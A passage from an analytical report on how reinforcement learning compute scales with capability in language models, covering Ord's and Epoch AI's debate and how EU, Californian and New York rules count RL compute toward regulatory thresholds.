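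There is less evidence on long tasks, where a model works for hours with tools. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that S-shaped curves very closely fit the average scores of five models on 134 tasks lasting up to 12 hours, and that the first 6.5 hours were enough to forecast the rest. However, the curves appear to plot scores against time spent on the task, not RL training compute. The fit also improved as more tasks were averaged, so scores on any one task may not follow a smooth curve. Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both leave long agent tasks to future work. Their largest models were Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters.

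### How these laws differ from those for pretraining

Pretraining laws predict next-token loss averaged over a large amount of text. RL laws predict scores on a specific set of problems, and scores are harder to predict even without RL. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that average loss can follow a smooth power law while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. They trained a neural network to extrapolate accuracy on 66 tasks without assuming a curve shape. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped fits.

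The prediction also depends on which problems are used for testing. Khatri and colleagues fit their curves to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, because those give the cleanest trend. Scores on public tests generally rose with the held-out pass rate, but with small batches they stopped improving while that rate was still rising. Tan and colleagues saw steady gains on other mathematics tests, almost none in code or science, and a decline on logic puzzles for some of the larger models. Pretraining laws are less affected, since the loss they predict is measured on text that covers almost every subject.

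The ceiling is a smaller difference between RL and pretraining than it first seems. Power laws for pretraining can also include a limit, and Khatri and colleagues show that their curve becomes a power law of this kind once compute is far past the midpoint. In practice, though, pretraining loss keeps falling steadily across the whole range of compute that developers can afford, while an RL run can come within a few percent of its ceiling in weeks. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes the recipe, the problems or the base model.

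Changing those also changes the constants. Pretraining recipes are settled enough that researchers can reuse constants across models with similar data and architecture, but RL recipes are not. Fixing the precision of a single layer moved Khatri's ceiling by nine points.

### What RL compute alone says to an outsider

Suppose a regulator learns that a developer has doubled the RL compute for its next model. With the exponent of the standard ScaleRL run, doubling adds almost a third of the total possible gain if the run is near its midpoint, but less than 1% if it has already reached 25,000 GPU-hours. The regulator cannot tell which case applies without knowing the midpoint, and the midpoint varied more than fourfold among Khatri's runs on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

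The unit of compute also makes prediction harder. Khatri's midpoints are in GPU-hours, so they depend on how busy the chips are. Part of ScaleRL's efficiency comes from software that cuts idle time by sending each new version of the model to the chips generating rollouts as soon as it is ready. A curve drawn in FLOP would largely miss that saving. An outsider with a FLOP total would have to convert it to GPU-hours at a rate that depends on the developer's software, or use a FLOP-based curve such as Tan's or Shen's, which comes from a different recipe.

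The developer is in a much better position because it has the pass rates from its own run, can fit the curve once the results begin to bend, and can check the forecast a few weeks later. An outsider could do the same arithmetic with the developer's log of results, or with the fitted constants if the developer declared them.

Constants from published experiments are a poor substitute for constants fitted to the model in question. Using the same recipe for both models, Tan found that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at about 50%. By the fitted slopes, ten times more RL compute would add about seven points to Llama's score and nine to Qwen's. For these two models, not knowing which base a developer had used would therefore affect a forecast about as much as a tenfold error in RL compute.

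## How much capability does more reinforcement learning compute buy at the frontier?

OpenAI's published charts suggest that ten times as much RL compute raises a model's score on competition mathematics by about 15 percentage points. Letting the trained model write three times as many tokens per problem raises the score by about the same amount. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made that comparison in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) and concluded that RL would soon become too expensive to scale much further. Epoch AI and several readers disputed parts of his argument. Controlled experiments on RL compute have mostly used small models, so the debate about the largest ones depends on a handful of charts.

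### Better answers and longer answers

RL can improve a model's answers at a given length and can also teach it to make good use of a larger token budget (the number of tokens it may generate on a task). Ord separated these effects using Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models, the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6.

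Sonnet 3.7's scores rose close to a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used. The older model's score lay a little below that line. That gap is the improvement at a fixed answer length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
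| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer answers took up to 30 times as many tokens, and so up to 30 times as much compute, to generate. Researchers at Epoch AI credited about half of the gains to RL after testing Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. Even in that mode it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their estimate for RL includes some gain from longer answers.

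According to Ord, RL taught the model to use such long answers productively, so the larger gain needed both the RL and the extra tokens. The last column therefore does not mean that Anthropic could have got most of the improvement without RL.

### Reading the slopes

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each over a 100-fold range on a logarithmic scale. Ord read the score as rising from about 33% to 66% on the RL chart and from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart. That is about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute and 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute.

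Ord then asked how much RL compute would raise the score from 20% to 80%. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes 60/16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. He treats the RL slope as exactly half the other slope, which gives four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. He checked this against the o3 launch chart, where the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

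Scores cannot follow a straight line to 100%, and Ord assumes that the charts show the middle of an S-curve. The last column of the table shows the results of fitting a logistic S-curve to each pair of readings.

| Chart | Range of RL compute | AIME score | RL increase for 20% to 80%, straight line | The same, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 launch | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
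| o3 launch | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

Ord's 10,000 is near the top of this range, which is reasonable for a rule of thumb. Small errors in reading the charts matter more. If each end of the o1 line were off by three points, the straight-line estimate could be anywhere from 1,200 to 28,000.

The same slopes imply that ten times the RL compute improves scores about as much as three times the tokens, because half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.2. Ord found this ratio in OpenAI's charts of score against tokens, where o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord says this would fit GPT-5 having used ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI has not published that figure, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. The o1 comparison is better evidence, but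 OpenAI may also have improved its data and algorithms between o1 and o3, which would reduce the tokens needed.

It is also unclear what the RL chart holds fixed. If o1's answers grew longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did, some of the 16.5 points came from longer answers, and the gain from RL at a fixed token budget is smaller than Ord's rule implies.

### Why the price rises

Ord accepts that, until 2025, RL added a lot of capability for little extra compute, because developers started from so little RL. In his example, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. OpenAI would have used about 9% more training compute for a gain equivalent to using three times as many tokens on every answer.

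Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total compute by (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, and the one after that by 9.2. Ord thought Grok 4 had reached this point because a chart in xAI's launch video showed RL about as large as pretraining, though without numbers. Cursor added 85% of the total compute used to train Composer 2.5. If all of that was RL, the model is well past this point, and another tenfold increase in RL would multiply its total compute by almost nine.

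Ord also estimated how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, found that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. For the same gain, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does, six instead of three, so Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold.

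He calls this an educated guess, and it is fragile because it multiplies exponents. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as tokens do, instead of twice as many, the million would fall to about 32,000.

### One bit per answer

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests a reason for the poor returns from RL compute. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

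In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets one result for a whole rollout. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits at 1%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a rollout might run to a million output tokens, which makes the gap about three million.

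R1-Zero shows that this ceiling can be a poor guide to performance. RL made the model's AIME score five times as high, even though its 5.3 million rollouts gave at most 5.3 million bits (less than a megabyte) about whether its answers were right. At 3 bits per token, pretraining offered about eight million times as much information.

Ord acknowledges that some information is more useful than other information, since whether an answer was right always bears on the task, while the exact wording of a hasty web comment teaches very little. He suspects that RL's low information yield limits the breadth of what a model learns more than its depth. In DeepMind's early Atari work, training on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. R1's uneven gains across subjects are at least consistent with his suspicion.

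Developers can get more information from a rollout by scoring partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off between pass-or-fail rewards, which take little compute but give less feedback, and models that score the intermediate reasoning, which give more feedback but need compute of their own.

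One reader of Ord's essay on RL scaling objected that RL's low information yield cannot explain a shallow slope in the curve of capability against compute. If RL needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same information, the curve shifts right on a logarithmic axis but keeps its slope. The slope changes only if the yield keeps falling during training.

Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit and suggested that longer rollouts might account for the difference. In DeepSeek's paper, average rollout length rises roughly linearly with the number of training steps. If length is proportional to the number of steps $n$, total tokens grow as $n^2$, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of $n$ would then gain half as much from a tenfold increase in compute as from a tenfold increase in steps. Ord was unsure of the assumptions.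 The reader accepted the calculation but pointed out that developers could control rollout length. He guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, instead of Ord's three times. One GPT generation would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million times more.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 and accepted much of Ord's argument. It agreed that for tasks a model can already solve with more tokens, adding tokens often seems more efficient than adding RL compute. It thought Ord might be underestimating the benefit of extra tokens, because he mostly left out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

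Its main doubt was about the data, because Ord read his slopes from a few points on a chart with the compute figures removed, and outsiders don't know the details that affect such curves. A later version of the o1 chart partly resolves this. It shows relative compute and confirms the 100-fold range, but doesn't show which operations the axis includes.

Epoch AI also thinks the slope has probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a tiny share of its training compute, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks. As evidence that the slope can change, Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which their ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of standard GRPO. If frontier developers had doubled their slope, 100 times the RL compute would match 100 times the tokens, rather than the 10,000 times in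 Ord's estimate. However, those experiments were far smaller than o3's training, and no developer has published a newer frontier curve to compare with OpenAI's.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. GPT-5.2 did the same with about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year overall, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle.

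This weakens Ord's claim that the cost of long answers will persist, but it doesn't test his estimate of the return on RL compute. Better base models, more concise reasoning and RL could all have contributed to the drop in tokens, and the FrontierMath comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Tasks that more tokens cannot solve

Epoch AI also argues that RL allows models to do tasks they could not do before with any number of tokens. A model's score rises with tokens and then levels off, and a reader of Ord's essay had similarly objected that more training raises the level at which it stops. He asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if it used 100 times as many tokens.

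Ord replied that he had never offered tokens as a replacement for RL. He argued that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer answers useful, so a developer pays for RL once but for the tokens every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI largely agrees, since harder tasks often need more steps. Ord's exchange rate therefore applies only while the score is still rising with tokens. Once the score levels off, three times as many tokens may add nothing, while ten times as much RL might still add a lot.

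In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online question session, Ord gave a more moderate forecast than in his essay. He thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that developers could afford another tenfold after that. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026, so this year's models do not yet test that forecast. He also argued that benchmark progress has become less representative, because developers mostly apply RL to skills they can check automatically and care about commercially.

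### Evidence from 2026

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest view of how answer length grows with RL. The ByteDance team trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming and tested it on 456 difficult problems. As RL continued, the model wrote longer answers, and its score rose linearly with the logarithm of their average length. This fits Ord's account, though the curve alone cannot show how much of the gain came from length.

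Two training changes improved the score at a given length, which supports Epoch AI's view. The first drew the length limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, so that correct answers near the maximum earned less on average. This made the line steeper. The second trained the model with RL to judge whether solutions were correct before training it to write them. At an average of about 70,000 tokens, the model solved about 38% of the problems with this preparation and 33% without it. Because the preparation was itself RL, the five-point gain came partly from extra RL compute and partly from the choice of task.

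Longer answers also made RL need more compute. At an average of 100,000 tokens, one training step took about four hours on 256 chips, or about two chip-hours per rollout. Zhang and colleagues therefore turned to using more tokens when the model answers. In their full system, sixteen copies of the model each write, check and revise a solution for up to sixteen rounds, using 7.6 million tokens per problem on average. The system's single final answer is right about as often as at least one of sixteen ordinary attempts is.

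*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested larger models at matched token budgets. It compared three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with budgets well beyond the usual ones. The last column divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, so that it can be compared with the 30 points that Ord read from the o1 chart.

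| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
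| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

All of these are well below 30. Some of the difference comes from testing further along the curve, where scores flatten. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. Ord had said that some tests give worse slopes than AIME, but his rate of three times the tokens for ten times the RL compute can't apply to HealthBench, where tripling the tokens adds almost nothing to the score.

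McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more tasks reliably, and solved some that older models did not solve even with very large budgets. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than the later models, which mostly kept improving. These results support the argument that training can raise the limit on what a model can solve. Newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks.

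None of this shows how much RL contributed, because the developers have not said how much RL compute these models used. A proper test needs a stated increase in RL compute on the same base model and scores for each version over the same range of budgets. No developer seems to have published both for a 2026 model.

Cursor scaled RL 20-fold for Composer 1.5, using the same pretrained model as Composer 1. By Ord's rule, Composer 1.5 should match Composer 1 with about √20 ≈ 4.5 times fewer tokens. If Cursor published both models' scores at different token counts, outsiders could test this prediction, although any changes to the RL tasks or algorithm would also affect the result.

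### Predicting a score from an RL figure

For a test like AIME, Ord's slopes give a rough formula for the score in the range where it still rises steadily:

$$S \approx S_0 + 15\log_{10}\frac{R}{R_0} + 30\log_{10}\frac{T}{T_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the score of an earlier model with RL compute $R_0$ and token budget $T_0$, and $R$ and $T$ are the new model's RL compute and token budget.

Suppose the earlier model scores 40% and the developer then uses ten times as much RL compute. With the same token budget, the new model should score about 55%. With a third of the tokens it would score about 40% again, hiding the gain from the extra RL. With ten times the tokens it would score about 85%. An outsider who knows the RL compute exactly but the token budget only to within a factor of ten could be wrong by 30 points, twice the error from misjudging RL compute by a factor of ten.

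Test rules can affect scores as much as the token budget does. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to the same question, which raised scores by amounts ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. They recommend reporting scores over a range of token budgets, along with the rules for submissions and feedback. A single score at a small budget may understate newer models most, because they often gain more from extra tokens.

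## Do reporting rules separate reinforcement learning from pretraining?

The laws that regulate AI models by training compute now count RL towards their thresholds, but none of their definitions divides the total by stage. A developer can therefore comply fully without giving outsiders the RL figure they would need to forecast a reasoning model's scores. The rules also differ on which parts of an RL run to count, and the AI industry's guidance on measuring compute does not mention RL.

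### RL in the legal totals

California and New York both name RL in their laws. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by ending pretraining early and putting the rest of its compute into RL. However, the statute does not define which computing counts as "for" RL. An ordinary reading would cover generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the weights, but a developer that counted only the updates would leave out at least a quarter of the operations.

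The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act defines the compute total almost exactly as California does, including the reference to RL. The first version of the act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature has since dropped the cost test and the distillation clause. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

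The European rule is less explicit. Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL plainly fits that description, though it is not one of the examples.

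An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count compute. It doesn't mention RL either, but two of its rules cover it. Developers must include all compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. They must also include the forward passes that generate any synthetic training data they keep private, even if they later discard some of it. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. Rollouts are private text that a model generates and then trains on, so this second rule should apply to them.

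The annex defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer counts cumulative compute. For other models, the developer counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. This arguably excludes the compute used to generate rollouts, so the same RL run could have two legal totals.

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to fine developers of these models began on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

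RL compute can determine whether a model crosses the European threshold. If Cursor's compute shares refer to operations, its Composer 2.5 model took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. If they refer to chip-hours, and RL ran at a tenth of pretraining's speed, the total is only about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or somewhat more because Cursor also did some continued pretraining.

The Commission lets developers use either the hardware method or a count based on the model's architecture, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For the architecture method, the Commission's text multiplies the operations in a full pass (one forward and one backward pass) by the number of full passes, but the formula printed below it uses the number of forward passes instead. The two numbers are equal in pretraining but differ in RL, where each token goes forward twice and backward only once. The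 correct figure for a simple RL run is 8N operations per token, while counting full passes gives 6N and counting forward passes gives 12N. Either way, the error is a third of the reported estimate, just outside the margin, though adding pretraining to the total would reduce the percentage error.

The 30% margin is for honest uncertainty and does not permit a developer to leave out a stage. But a regulator who receives a single number can't tell whether an underestimate comes from uncertainty or from an omitted stage. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be within the margin.

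The industry's guidance has no rule for any of this. The Frontier Model Forum is a collaboration between major AI companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists its guidance as one of only two open sets of guidelines on counting compute, while noting that the Forum represents industry interests. The Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends counting operations equally at every precision and leaving out discarded versions of a model, but it does not discuss rollouts or graders. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. DeepSeek could have treated the RL for R1-Zero as such an approximation, since it came to less than 4% of pretraining even by chip-hours.

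The Forum also recommends that a developer with several variants of one base model report only the best one in any six-month period. This would hide much of the growth in RL. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on a single base, as two industry analysts claim, the models differ mainly in their post-training. They came out about four months apart, so OpenAI might have had to report only o3.

### Who has to state a figure

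California counts RL compute towards its threshold but does not require developers to report the total. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. Because the report doesn't have to include compute, a reader learns only that the model passed 10²⁶ operations.

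California's Department of Technology must review the definition and recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. RL makes both harder, because a developer may not decide how much RL to do until it has seen the finished base model, and outsiders have found RL compute much harder to estimate than pretraining compute.

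European developers have to document a compute figure. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission lists "computational resources" among the contents of the technical documentation, alongside the architecture, the training process and energy consumption. Developers give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The list does not include compute by stage.

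Developers deal with the AI Office mostly through a Code of Practice, which they can follow to show that they comply. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, says that under the Code's third draft, developers would give compute figures to the AI Office or national authorities, but not to the companies that build on their models. The submission calls the figures potentially "highly sensitive".

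Developers probably already have separate figures for RL and pretraining. Under the guidelines, a developer that uses the hardware method may estimate compute separately for each period with a constant number of chips, then add up the results. Since RL runs at a different speed from pretraining and often on a different number of chips, a careful developer would calculate the two stages separately. The rule requires only the total, but the Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions, so it could ask to see the calculations.

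European law comes closest to requiring a separate figure when one company post-trains another company's model. A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only its changes and the new training data. If Cursor offers Composer 2.5 in the EU, its documentation would cover its own continued pretraining, SFT and RL, separately from the base model's pretraining. A developer that pretrains and post-trains its own model doesn't have to document the two stages separately. Nvidia's post-training of Llama-Nemotron Ultra used far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so the rule would not require Nvidia to document its RL.

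A company also needs to know the base model's compute to apply the one-third test. The industry submission points out that the company may have no way to find this out, since the original developer doesn't have to disclose it.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for training done after the base model. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. If fine-tuning included RL, developers would have had to count that stage's compute separately. The threshold was high, though, and R1-Zero's RL used less than a two-thousandth of it.

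### Three proposals for counting

Erben and colleagues give the most detailed treatment of RL, proposing three rules in a study they wrote for the Commission's research service. The study predates the final guidelines and does not represent the Commission's position.

- Count computation that updates the final model's weights, and computation that produces inputs for those updates and depends on the model's current state.
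- Report the total by both the token count method and the hardware method.
- Allow developers to leave out the details of operations that together take less than 20% of training compute.

Under the first rule, rollouts count but reusable synthetic data does not. A rollout is useful because the current version of the model generated it, so the update can reinforce what that version did well. Reusable synthetic data is more like an ordinary dataset, since any developer could train any model on it.

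Erben and colleagues test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. The search counts under the rule because the positions were valuable for reflecting the program's play at that moment. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. For a language model that uses each rollout once, this would miss only a quarter, but the share grows if the developer discards many rollouts or has another model reason at length about each one.

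The second rule gives odd results for RL. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, though an annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters at the 1.4-fold gap they found on average, where the means are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower estimate. For R1-Zero's RL, a rollout count gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while chip-hours give about 1.3 × 10²³ if the chips ran at the same share of peak speed as in pretraining. The geometric mean is then about 2.9 × 10²², more than twice the harmonic mean of about 1.2 × 10²².

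The gap closes if the developer uses the share of peak speed its chips reached during RL. But developers usually find that share by counting tokens, so the hardware estimate would no longer be an independent check. Erben and colleagues also note that current tools can't measure utilisation separately when two processes share a chip, for example when one trains in 16-bit and the other generates text in 8-bit. They think such sharing is rare in frontier training. RL combines training and text generation, although developers often run them on separate chips or at different times.

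Erben and colleagues derived the 20% in the third rule from the 1.4-fold gap. After averaging, a typical estimate was still off by a factor of about 1.18, which they rounded up. They reasoned that detail smaller than the measurement error adds little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Developers would certify that everything they had not itemised came to less than 20% in total, and the regulator could still ask about any technique that worried it.

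DeepSeek-R1 shows where this allowance falls short. Erben and colleagues believed that about 20% of R1's compute budget had gone to post-training, which would put it right at the limit, but the estimate they relied on put RL at 20% of pretraining compute. That is about 17% of the total, which is within the allowance. DeepSeek's chip-hours and rollout counts give far smaller shares. By every estimate except Erben and colleagues' own, DeepSeek could have left out the details of its RL.

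The allowance also grows with the model. RL makes up less than 20% of the total whenever it uses less than a quarter as much compute as pretraining. For a base model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, RL could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.5 times the European threshold and at least 1,900 times the compute used for R1-Zero's RL.

Even a developer that splits its chip time equally between pretraining and RL might qualify, because RL would account for only 12% to 31% of the operations under the utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assumed.

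The regulator's power to ask for more information only helps if it knows there is something to ask about. Elsewhere in the study, Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of each training phase's cluster specifications, utilisation rates and training time. Those records would be enough to calculate RL's chip-hours and would suit RL better than the 20% allowance does. But they say they have limited insight into how RL for reasoning works and can't yet give definitive guidance on it.

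A fixed percentage makes less sense if some training techniques raise capability more per unit of compute than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that they do, using reasoning training as its main example.

### Where the rules disagree

The table shows how the three most detailed sets of rules treat the parts of an RL run and the work around it. Some entries are interpretations because none of the three covers every part.

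| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts that the update uses | counted | counted | not addressed |
| Generating rollouts that the developer discards | counted | left out | not addressed |
| Running a model as a grader | probably counted | counted | not addressed |
| Training the grader beforehand | left out | left out | not addressed |
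| Training PPO's reward-predicting network | left out | probably counted | not addressed |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | counted | left out | not addressed |
| Training a teacher model | left out | left out | not addressed |
| Discarded runs and failed experiments | left out | left out | left out |

The difference could be large for PPO, which trains a reward-predicting network together with the main model. The Commission excludes that network's training, while Erben and colleagues would include the training of any second model that learns together with the main one. If the network is as large as the main model, a simple PPO run takes about 16N operations per token, of which about 10N would count under the Commission's rule.

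Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly leave it out. The Commission excludes only publicly accessible synthetic data, reasoning that developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the recital supports the opposite reading. They argue that auditors would struggle to tell which model wrote a text, and that the compute count should not depend on whether a company generates its data or buys it.

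The industry submission asked the Commission to drop the requirement, arguing that developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset and that isolating the compute behind the part they use is "technically infeasible". The Commission's final rule largely avoids that problem by counting everything the developer generated, whether or not it was used. A developer still needs records of what it generated, which may be difficult for a pretraining mixture that many teams assembled over several years. Keeping those records is much easier for RL, where the software generates the text during the run.

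Compute is harder to count when the data comes from another company's model. Microsoft used o3-mini's answers for Phi-4-reasoning, but to count the compute of the forward passes that produced them, an outsider would need o3-mini's number of active parameters, which OpenAI has not published. Erben and colleagues warn that the hardware method also fails in this case, because the developer can't monitor chips it reaches only through a paid service.

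In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" and can gain abilities that took a great deal of compute to produce. The Commission still does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues agree, because nobody can say how much of that compute contributed to the quality of the teacher's answers. Even if someone measured the student's improvement, they could not reliably convert it into a number of operations. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would also put every small model that learned from a frontier model above the threshold.

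New York's original bill covered distilled models regardless of how much compute they took. The text from the New York State Senate defined distillation as any supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That would have covered a model fine-tuned on a frontier model's reasoning, but apparently not one trained by RL with a frontier model as its grader. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law does not cover distilled models.

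Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a distillation campaign. Under the Commission's guidelines, MiniMax would have to count the compute Claude used to generate this private training data, an amount it could only guess, but not the compute used to train Claude.

The exclusion also applies within a single company. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on rewritten answers from R1-Zero, which makes R1-Zero a teacher. DeepSeek lists 147,000 chip-hours for the two models. About 46,000 of these would count toward R1 under the Commission's rules, for its own training and the creation of its SFT data, and about 41,000 under Erben and colleagues' rules. Both leave out the 101,000 hours of RL in which R1-Zero learned to reason. DeepSeek would have to count those hours if it reported R1-Zero, but the Forum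 would let it report only the better variant.

All three sets of rules leave out failed runs and experiments. The Commission excludes compute that helps a model only through lessons people learn from it. Erben and colleagues compare discarded runs to earlier research, which contributes to every new model but isn't counted in its compute total.

The exclusion covers a lot of compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took only about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax also spent less than a quarter on final runs, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Spending outside final runs includes synthetic data generation, some of which the Commission does count.

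Leaving out failed experiments seems right for predicting what one model can do. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that already knows which methods work could train an equally good model without repeating the failed experiments. A regulator that wants to know how quickly a developer can improve its next model would need the larger figure, which includes trials of RL problems and graders.

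RL also makes it harder to separate experiments from the training run itself. Microsoft continued RL on Phi-4-reasoning-plus for 35 steps past the version it released, then discarded the later version. Erben and colleagues count choosing training data by the model's current performance as part of training, which would include trial runs to find questions of the right difficulty, even though these look like preparation. A developer that screened its questions with an older model could leave the same work out of its training total.

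## Which line items would a declaration need?

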